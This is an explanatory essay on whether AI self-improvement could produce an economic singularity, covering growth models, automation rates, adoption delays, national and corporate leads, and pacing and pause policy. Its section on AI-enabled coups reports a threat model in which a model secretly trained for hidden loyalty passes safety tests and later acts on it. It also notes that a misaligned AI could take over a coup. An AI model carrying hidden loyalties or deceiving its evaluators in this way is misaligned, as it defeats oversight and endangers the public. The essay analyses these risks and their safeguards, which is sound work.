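Both scenarios contain the loop that could produce a singularity, but it takes decades to matter because people still do the remaining tasks. Even in the fast scenario, income in the March version of the model doesn't become infinite until shortly before 2060. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the slow scenario, a future with this limit and one with full automation look the same for about 75 years, so we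 couldn't tell from the economic data of the next few decades which one we were heading for.

The long-run results also depend on settings that Jones and Tonetti are still revising, while the forecasts for 2060 have stayed fairly stable. In January, with σ at 0.5, the slow scenario ended in an explosion after well over a century, and they put the gain by 2060 at 19%. By March they had lowered σ to 0.3. The gain by 2060 fell to 13%, and instead of exploding, growth rose over a long period towards a steady 19% a year.

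### How fast machines take over the remaining tasks

AI developers expect a far larger effect than this, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that the model gives them little reason to change their minds, because nothing in it is specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas, so AI that improves AI can't advance faster than the rest of research. Inventors in the model can't target the tasks that slow everything else down. It also has no digital workers, whose number could grow as fast as companies buy chips. And data from the past 40 years or more may be a poor guide to a technology that changed character in the last few.

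Inventors have a reason to work on weak links, because weak links are expensive, but they had the same reason throughout the twentieth century and machines still took over only 1.7% of human tasks a year. The objection about digital workers is stronger, because the workforce in the model grows by 1% a year, whereas a company can copy a capable AI onto every chip it owns.

Most of the disagreement comes down to how fast machines take over the tasks that people still do. In the model, if machines improve and multiply fast enough to keep capital's share of income steady, income per person grows at roughly

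growth in people's own productivity + (automation rate)/(1 − σ)

where the automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The table uses Jones and Tonetti's values of 0.5% for the first term and 0.3 for σ.

| Automation rate per year | Time until half the remaining human tasks are gone | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (US business since 1950) | 41 years | about 3% |
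| 4.2% (computer industry) | 17 years | about 6.5% |
| 7% | 10 years | about 10% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | about 29% |

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase automation's contribution by 40%, while raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 20% would increase it almost twelvefold. Someone who expects AI to automate half of the remaining tasks within ten years is assuming a faster rate than the computer industry's, so "Moore's Law everywhere" isn't an upper limit for people who expect very capable AI soon.

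Faster automation would raise growth only for as long as it lasted. If AI took over all the cognitive tasks in ten years and then failed to automate the physical ones, the automation rate would fall back and growth would fall with it. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class, all of which take more than software.

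### When several weak loops add up to a strong one

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, other feedback loops can make up for a software loop that is too weak by itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors whose discoveries make one another more productive. One feedback loop is technological. For example, better chips speed up software research, and better software helps to design chips. The other is economic, as higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

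A small example with two sectors shows how this can happen. Suppose AI does all software research, where returns are 0.8, so the software loop alone would die out. Suppose it also does 5% of chip research, where returns are about 5. The AI workforce depends on both software and chips. If it doubles, software research effort also doubles, which produces 0.8 of a doubling in software. Chip research effort rises by about 5% of a doubling, which produces 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 of a doubling in chips. Together they enlarge the AI workforce by 1.05 doublings, just enough to make the next round faster. Adding the economic loop would raise the total.

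In the paper's simulation, which uses recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. The example suggests why such a small share can matter, but it leaves out the years that chip makers need to turn a better design into working chips. The six-year figure therefore reflects the strength of the feedback loops in a simple model and is a poor guide to when a singularity would occur.

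*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, puts the same condition in terms of money. Growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Extra equipment has diminishing returns today, since a second laptop adds less to a worker's output than the first. AI that can also replace the worker weakens this limit.

Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth, as long as AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti disagree with their critics about that speed. Both papers combine feedback with weak links, and they differ mostly over whether recent AI progress or seventy years of ordinary automation better predicts what happens next.

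### Why firms may be slow to use what AI can do

Firms may take years to adopt AI for a task it can already do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from its development into products and from the spread of those products. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. People then start to use the product and, more slowly, change how they work to suit it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades because each stage has its own pace.

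One cause of delay is the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. If a job has 20 steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job correctly only 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 98%. A benchmark that scores single steps would show a gain of about five points, but the same gain could let a firm use the tool without someone supervising it.

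Law and habit cause further delay. A hospital can't hand over prescribing to a machine until regulators allow it and someone accepts liability for the mistakes. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write ten times as many documents, a judge still has to decide the case. Earlier technologies also spread slowly. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the research races that made them famous.

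*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption, but argues that they understate how much AI will eventually change the world. The two positions are partly compatible, since a technology can spread slowly and still change the world more than any other.

The comparison with electricity is also flawed because factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors. An AI that can use the same software, email and documents as an office worker requires much less rebuilding, and it could help plan the rest. New firms can also start with AI instead of converting to it. Office firms that hesitate may lose to competitors that don't, so slow adoption is a weaker obstacle there than in medicine, law or construction, where rules and physical work limit how fast any firm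 can change.

### Robots and factories that build more of themselves

Better software changes physical production less than any other part of the economy. The biggest change there would come from machines that could reproduce themselves. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, a dollar of capital (machines, buildings and equipment) supports about 40 cents of output a year. The economy invests a fifth of that output, which adds 8 cents of new capital, while 5 cents' worth of existing capital wears out, so capital grows by about 3% a year.

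Normally such growth can't last without more workers or better technology, because each new machine needs someone to operate it. If robots could do all the work of building and running robots and factories, that limit would disappear, and the growth rate of the whole economy would be

(share of output invested) × (output per dollar of capital) − (wear)

With today's numbers this is still only 3%. Investing half of all output would raise it to 15%. If better robots then doubled the output from each dollar of capital, it would reach 35%. Each of these rates is constant, so self-reproducing machines alone would produce exponential growth, not a singularity. Growth would keep accelerating only if research kept making the machines more productive. Building time also limits growth. If a robot factory takes two years to build a copy of itself and its robots, the number of factories can't grow by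 more than about 41% a year.

Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, find that automating production alone would sharply raise growth, whereas automating research alone might not. AI developers are automating research first. Their models already do a good part of AI research, while people still do most of the wiring, nursing and building. If robots stay clumsy or expensive, a software explosion could end with people still doing most of these tasks, which would limit economic growth.

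If robots become as capable as people, the weak links will be things that no robot can copy, such as land, ores and energy. Their scarcity will also affect whether wages rise or fall, a question Trammell and Korinek leave open. AI could help improve robots by learning to control cheap hardware well enough that it doesn't need to be precise. This is probably the most important way progress in software could spread to the physical economy.

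### What growth figures can and can't show

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet. That record doesn't fit the "Moore's Law everywhere" scenario, in which growth was already 4.7% in 2020. The scenario is more useful as a picture of what could follow if machines throughout the economy began to improve at the pace of Moore's Law, whenever that happened.

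The record is much weaker evidence against a software explosion. If software became infinitely productive over five years, the table of gains above implies that output would rise by 1% or 2% in total, which would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Ordinary booms and recessions would hide that. Jones and Tonetti's productivity data also end in 2023, before AI agents did much work.

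Economists' forecasts for AI as a whole are almost as hard to check. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7. Productivity growth has a long-run average of 1.2%, so nobody could detect an increase of less than 0.1 points, and an increase of 0.7 would take several years to stand out. GDP is a worse guide than productivity, because building data centres raises GDP whether or not the AI inside them is useful. A clearer sign that the gains were spreading would be several years of unusually fast productivity growth in industries that produce little software, such as construction and health care.

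AI could be dangerous even if it has little effect on GDP. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward the harm, because a chain needs every link to work and an attacker has to break only one. An AI that is superhuman only at software might add 2% to national income, but someone could still use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

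## A singularity confined to one company or country

What someone could do with AI that is superhuman at software depends partly on whether anyone else has it. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world or its gains would spread to everyone. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

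### One project or a whole economy

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns tools that are good at improving one another, and it keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this was because good tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He expected AI to improve in the same way, so the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

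*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, ending in a single AI far more intelligent than anything else around. He thought it would be very hard for AI systems of different designs to trade what they had learned. Two AIs that each saw an apple for the first time would form their own concepts of it, so their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Learning from the raw data would be easier for each AI than buying knowledge from another, and an AI's improvements to its own code would be useless to the others. The gains would therefore stay with the AI that made them and compound.

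Yudkowsky later compared two historical cases. Ideas cross borders, so China could grow faster than Australia by importing knowledge that others had already produced. Hominid genes never reached chimpanzees, so chimpanzees fell further and further behind. He described two extreme scenarios for AI, which differ in these conditions:

| | One project pulls ahead | Gains spread |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to share what they learn | Similar enough to trade knowledge and code |
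| Number of leading projects | Few | Many |
| Main source of improvement | The AI's own work on itself | Other AIs and published research |
| Best use of a discovery | Keep it | Sell it |
| Projects that fall behind | The leader can shut them down | They catch up by copying |

Yudkowsky thought that fast enough self-improvement would outweigh all the other conditions. If a trick led to superintelligence within five seconds, a case he considered implausible, no rival would happen to discover the same trick in those five seconds. In 2008 Hanson had argued that one project could get that far ahead only through a dense series of powerful insights into how to design an AI, and he had seen no sign of such a series in AI research. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he considered far from enough.

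Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's picture fits today's AI very well. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, yet developers now get most of the way with a general design and an enormous amount of text. He argued in *How Different AGI Software* that an AI with human-level skills across the economy would need a range of abilities more like a nation's than a firm's. That is a weaker reason to expect many contributors now that a handful of companies have built models with much of that range. Yudkowsky relied on a variety of designs, but that variety has mostly disappeared, and nearly all those companies use the Transformer, which Google published. By 2013 he had already moved some way towards Hanson's view, because open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing algorithms.

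Readers of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* still disagree about which of the two was right about AI systems sharing what they learn. One points out that people can merge image generators by averaging their weights. Another replies that developers mostly train new systems without reusing anything from old ones. Models can also learn from each other's written answers, even when they work differently internally.

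### What a six-month lead is worth

Ord expects self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely because it can widen the leader's lead. Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart. At the usual pace, the leader is always six months of progress ahead. But if AI makes the leader's progress ten times faster from 1 January, and the rival's from 1 July, then by 1 July the leader has made what would once have been five years of progress.

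Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. If so, the leader's software would normally be twice as efficient as the rival's, but after the speed-up it would be 1,024 (2^10) times as efficient. The table also gives this ratio for shorter lags, once both companies are progressing at the speed shown.

| Rival's lag | Usual speed | Twice the usual speed | Ten times the usual speed |
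|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2 | 32 |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 week | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.3 |

Yudkowsky imagined a lead of seven days growing into an unbridgeable gap. Progress would have to be about 260 times faster than usual for a one-week lead to amount to a factor of 1,024. A much smaller speed-up would give a lead of several months the same factor. The right-hand column is still not the most likely case, since Davidson and Houlden gave only about a 20% chance that software gains would compress more than ten years of progress into one.

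The rival's lag, measured in time, never grows. If the leader's software reaches a limit, the rival reaches the same limit six months later and the gap closes. The leader then keeps an advantage only if it has used those months to gain something that lasts.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

One lasting gain would be a dominant share of the world economy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that two economies growing at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. If growth rates rise as economies get larger, the larger economy's share increases. Suppose two economies start with 60% and 40% of total output, and each adds output at a rate proportional to the square of its current output. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger has 86% of the total. When the larger has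 grown a hundredfold, it has 98%.

Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a bloc of all other countries would outgrow it if it went alone. To outgrow that bloc, it would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

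But no country makes everything it needs, so leaving the trading system would be expensive. Forethought imagines output falling to a third everywhere. In that scenario, the leader still has the larger share and soon recovers, because its economy is doubling every year or faster. This assumes that every country loses equally. A country that leads in software but buys its chip-making machines abroad could lose much more than its rivals.

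Forethought takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leading country's technology. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their AI's work to businesses abroad. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid some of its companies' most profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

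A single company would face a harder task. Forethought supposes that a company has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the monopoly lasted nine more months, the company's capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion and overtake the rest of the world. Forethought originally expected a doubling time of about a year, though it later said that faster doubling was more plausible after a software explosion. A government would also have strong security reasons to step in well before the company overtook the rest of the world.

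Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it can only be captured in space. A country that produced 90% of world output for a while, and took the same share of the solar system, would keep its advantage after others caught up in technology.

### What widens a lead and what closes it

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on many of the factors that determine how far ahead a winner gets. A lead tends to grow when early success brings resources for the next round, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to shrink when information leaks, and when competitors follow common standards or depend on each other for supplies.

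Compute is the most important resource for AI. A company with better software can get more out of each chip, so it can afford to pay more for chips than its rivals, and its demonstrations attract investors to fund the purchases. If it ends up owning most of the world's AI chips, a rival that copies its software still can't run as many artificial researchers.

Keeping the best models for internal use also widens a lead. The model behind OpenAI's October mathematics papers was unreleased, and METR's assessment of Anthropic included models that only Anthropic's employees could use. Companies normally have good reason to sell what they make. Yudkowsky compared a useful discovery to a Stephen King novel, which earns far more from hundreds of thousands of readers than it could if King left it in a drawer. But fast self-improvement could make a model worth more to its developer for research than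 for sale, and keeping it would then be the better choice.

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the best public American models. They are further behind the models that American companies use internally. One reason they stay so close is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to reproduce a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This copies skills that may have taken the stronger model's developer a lot of compute to find.

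OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but both companies forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese developers also learn from American methods, which doesn't require access to anyone's model. Forethought points out that DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American companies' training techniques and improving on them.

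If distillation is the main reason the Chinese models are so close, American companies could widen the gap by holding models back. Suppose a rival needs three months to copy a model after its release. The rival is three months behind if the leader releases each model immediately, and six months behind if the leader first uses it privately for three months. At ten times the usual speed, that delay raises the leader's advantage from 32-fold to 1,024-fold. If distillation is only a minor factor, holding models back would matter much less, because Chinese researchers would find most of the methods themselves.

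Rivals also learn from published work, staff who change employers, and theft. Sometimes a hint is enough. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 included a chart showing that more thinking time brought better results, and Forethought notes that this chart made it much easier for others to build something similar. Secrecy can slow this learning, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's report.

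Automating research could make secrets easier to keep. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI does the research, no human will know the important details, so a rival will have nobody to hire, bribe or replace with a spy. The commenter thinks that even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow the rest of the world, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. The commenter is probably right about staff, but automation also makes theft more rewarding. Someone who stole the model's weights would have the artificial researcher itself, including whatever it had learned in training, and could run copies of it the same day.

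### How a lead could become political power

People who seize power by force have always needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running, and a coup can fail if they refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies, and they describe three ways it might happen.

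A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. An executive or engineer at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the model might pass its safety tests, then act on that loyalty once the army had installed it in its robots. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and use it to gather power until nobody could stop them.

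Of the three dangers, only sole access to the best AI requires a large lead. A president could automate an army with AI that every other country also had, and a secret loyalty could spread through a model that millions of people use. If AI builds its own successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Sharing the best models more widely would therefore reduce the danger from sole access but not the other two. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend guarding against those two with independent audits for hidden loyalties, rules that stop AI from helping with a coup, and buying AI for critical systems from several suppliers.

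One objection is that plotters would lose control of their own coup. A commenter on the report argues that they would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could hardly have people monitor it, so a misaligned AI could very easily take over instead. This gives a careful person a reason not to try, but it wouldn't stop an overconfident one.

A company's dependence on others is a better reason for doubt. Its data centres need electricity, its chips come from other firms, and police can enter its offices. Software that is a thousand times more efficient doesn't change this until it controls weapons, infrastructure or officials. The danger is greater where a government works closely with the country's leading AI company, because the government already controls the army.

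### Who would not want this

People in other countries would have the most obvious reason to object. They might become richer by buying from the leader, but they would depend on its goodwill, with nothing to offer that it couldn't make for itself. If the lead came from a coup, most people in the leading country would be in the same position. Forethought adds that shutting other democracies out of trade would make everyone poorer, including Americans, and would go against many Americans' values.

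Members of a winning bloc might also regret joining it. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a common ideology or a strong government could prevent such a split. Hanson suggested that competing developers could own large shares in one another, so if one won, the others would still profit. That would protect AI companies' shareholders, but not people who own no shares.

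Some people would welcome a large lead if they trusted whoever held it. Yudkowsky hoped that a well-intentioned project might get far enough ahead to stop dangerous competitors. Hanson pointed out that anyone who announced a plan to build an AI that would take over the world would appear to be declaring war, even if they said its values would be kind.

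## Preventing or slowing a singularity by choice

Governments or the companies themselves could also end the race by deciding to slow AI down. Chalmers listed deliberate prevention among the defeaters that could stop an intelligence explosion. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Their central claim, Fortune (2026) reports, was that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and were not calling for an immediate slowdown.

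### Where people could interrupt the loop

| Where to act | Who could act | What they would have to verify | Ways around the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Countries that make chips or chip-making machines; local authorities that approve data centres | How many chips exist and who uses them | Smuggling; renting chips abroad |
| Large training runs | Governments, or companies by agreement | How much computing each run uses | Training an equally good model with less computing |
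| AI's work on AI research | Companies and their regulators | What models do inside the company | Labelling research as product work; passing it to another firm |
| Release | Regulators, or a company on its own | Which models customers can use | Keeping the model for internal use |

Release is the easiest point to control because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. But a company that can't sell its newest model can still use it for research, and has more chips free to do so, though it loses revenue that would have bought more chips.

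Limits on AI's work in AI research would act directly on the loop of AI self-improvement, but they are the hardest to check. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that companies define the term differently, and that developers have for years used models to write code for their successors. By Anthropic's count, Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, where "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under supervision. A legal limit on that share would work only if every company counted it the same way. A request to make a program faster also looks the same whether the program serves customers or trains the next model. That is one reason Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares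 them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

A ban on large training runs might need very broad monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training, and that the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated for now, since only a few companies can afford a leading training run and the data centres are hard to hide. It could become true later, because if software efficiency kept tripling every year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. A pause that also covered research would slow these efficiency gains, but its enforcers would then have to monitor researchers as well as data centres.

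### What a cap and a waiting period do to the loop

A cap on research compute lowers k in the equation dA/dt = kA^p. If the cap halves the speed of research at every level of AI, each advance takes twice as long, so a loop that would have reached infinity in one year reaches it in two.

A waiting period works differently. If a company can't use a new model for AI research until a time w has passed, the speed of research depends on the AI of that earlier date:

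dA/dt = kA(t − w)^p

A is now finite at every date, however large p is, because research during the next interval w uses only levels of AI that already exist. The table adds a three-month wait to the case p = 2, in which A is 1 until the start and would otherwise become infinite one year later.

| Level of AI | Months without a wait | Months with a wait | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4.3 | 6 | 1.7 |
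| 2.9 | 7.8 | 12 | 4.2 |
| 7.5 | 10.4 | 18 | 7.6 |
| 47 | 11.7 | 24 | 12.3 |
| infinite | 12 | never | – |

The wait has little effect early on but a large effect once AI is improving quickly. A cap slows research from the first day, so the two complement each other.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a "speed limit" of this kind as one of five principles for legislation. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These medians come from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly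 greater capabilities", so a company could make many updates that are each too small to trigger the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company continues it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. Even if, as he optimistically supposes, six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability, waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days.

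Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (probably a slight underestimate), because research continues in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links investor pressure to the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90. Anthropic had listed its shares earlier that month.

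### Laws, talks and votes at the end of 2026

Members of the US Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but they would affect the pace of development differently. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and that the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would mainly affect release. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

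The bill's weakness is its timing. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to exist.

A California bill from December 2026 would act sooner. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*, it would cap research compute and impose a waiting period, both from 1 April 2027, but it doesn't yet set the size of the cap or the length of the wait. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they describe how companies could evade it. The limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and better algorithms may already let a new model below that threshold outperform the older, larger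 models that a company could still use during the wait. Startups could do the research with a big developer's models and pass the results back. Independent checks of companies' compute figures would not begin until October 2028.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. Losing the European market would be expensive, but a developer could still use a restricted model for research elsewhere.

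The United States and China have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. After talks in November, President Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Neither step slows development. The channel could make a later agreement easier, but a treaty limiting the pace of development would need inspections that neither country has accepted.

In November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. Their usual complaints were about electricity bills, water and pollution. Such votes can delay construction and raise its cost, but they leave existing chips running, and developers can build elsewhere. Some people also support slowing AI itself. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown, and the AI Safety Newsletter reports that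 more than 50,000 people signed a letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Whether slowing down gives away the lead

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the main obstacle, which is that the companies might all prefer a slower race, but none can slow down alone without falling behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that China is seldom more than six to twelve months behind them.

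A company or country that slows down alone can delay the frontier by no more than the length of its lead, however much it slows. Suppose the leader is twelve months of progress ahead and drops to half speed while its rival keeps its pace. The rival catches up after 24 months, by which time the leader has lost twelve months of progress. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up after twelve months and the loss is the same.

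That calculation assumes that a slowdown wouldn't also slow the rival. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. How much time this adds depends on how far Chinese progress relies on copying, which nobody outside those companies knows well.

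In *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues against a pause by the leading AI companies. He thinks safety measures cost money, so companies can afford them only if they have a lead. If the leaders paused, he says, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

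The blogger Scott Alexander also favours a lead as a fallback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, explains that Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a strategy built around "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". If a global pause fails, he wants the more careful companies to get as far ahead as possible, then use the lead to work on safety. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies that this fallback is functionally the same as racing because you believe you are the good guys. The fallback does at least include a point at which the racing stops, but the company itself would decide when that point had come, with its rivals close behind.

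The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops capability research, moves its capability researchers to safety and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. This limits what the company can lose, and the company can define the pause to suit its own teams. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really responded, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

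### Whether a pause prevents a singularity or postpones it

A pause can't remove knowledge of how to build AI, so it prevents a singularity only as long as people enforce it. Enforcement would get harder as chips improved and more countries could afford a large training run. Most supporters therefore want work done during the delay. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because studying the dangers of AI on the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

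Lifland thinks the safety problem will take many years to solve. Since no American lead is that long, he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, American development would resume, as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. They disagree mainly about how long the safety problem will take to solve, and neither has a solved case on which to base an estimate.

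A pause could also make a later explosion faster. Computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so if a two-year pause stopped research but not chip-making, research would restart with about eleven times as much compute. In the equations, k is proportional to C^λ, so with λ at 0.5 the loop would run 3.3 times as fast, and an explosion that would have taken a year would take less than four months. Governments could avoid most of this speed-up by limiting chip production as well, or by lifting the restrictions in stages. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for research, but they would still want many to serve customers.

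Researchers also disagree about when a pause would be best. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at about 20% and thinks it is too early to pause. They agree that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. A later pause would give researchers better models to study, but a treaty could take years to negotiate, and there would be little time for that if Kokotajlo's forecast is right.

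### What a year of delay would cost

If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the harm a delay would do to people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. Even if AI would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points would save more lives than it lost. AI would prevent only some deaths, which lowers this threshold, and so does counting future generations. If Amodei is right about what an extra year or two could achieve, a delay of that length is easily worth the harm.

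The answer changes if the pause might never end. By the same reckoning, a 5% chance of a permanent pause would raise the threshold by up to five percentage points. wolajacy (2026) considers this danger decisive. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* argues that AI progress depends on huge investment, which a pause would end and which would be difficult to restart. The post says that AI would then advance only through the slow improvement of chips.

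Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of never restarting AI development is low, because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable. wolajacy's argument partly supports her, since chips that kept improving would eventually make AI research cheap again. If the cost of computing halved every two years, it would fall tenfold in less than seven. A lost decade is more plausible than a permanent end to AI, though the difference may not matter to people who are ill now.

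### How the process could stop without a plan

Investors could cause a slowdown without any government choosing one. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, spending on compute and data can sustain acceleration when the software loop is too weak to do so by itself. If investors stopped spending, that acceleration would die out. A software loop strong enough to sustain itself would survive the loss of funding, as long as someone kept the existing data centres running.

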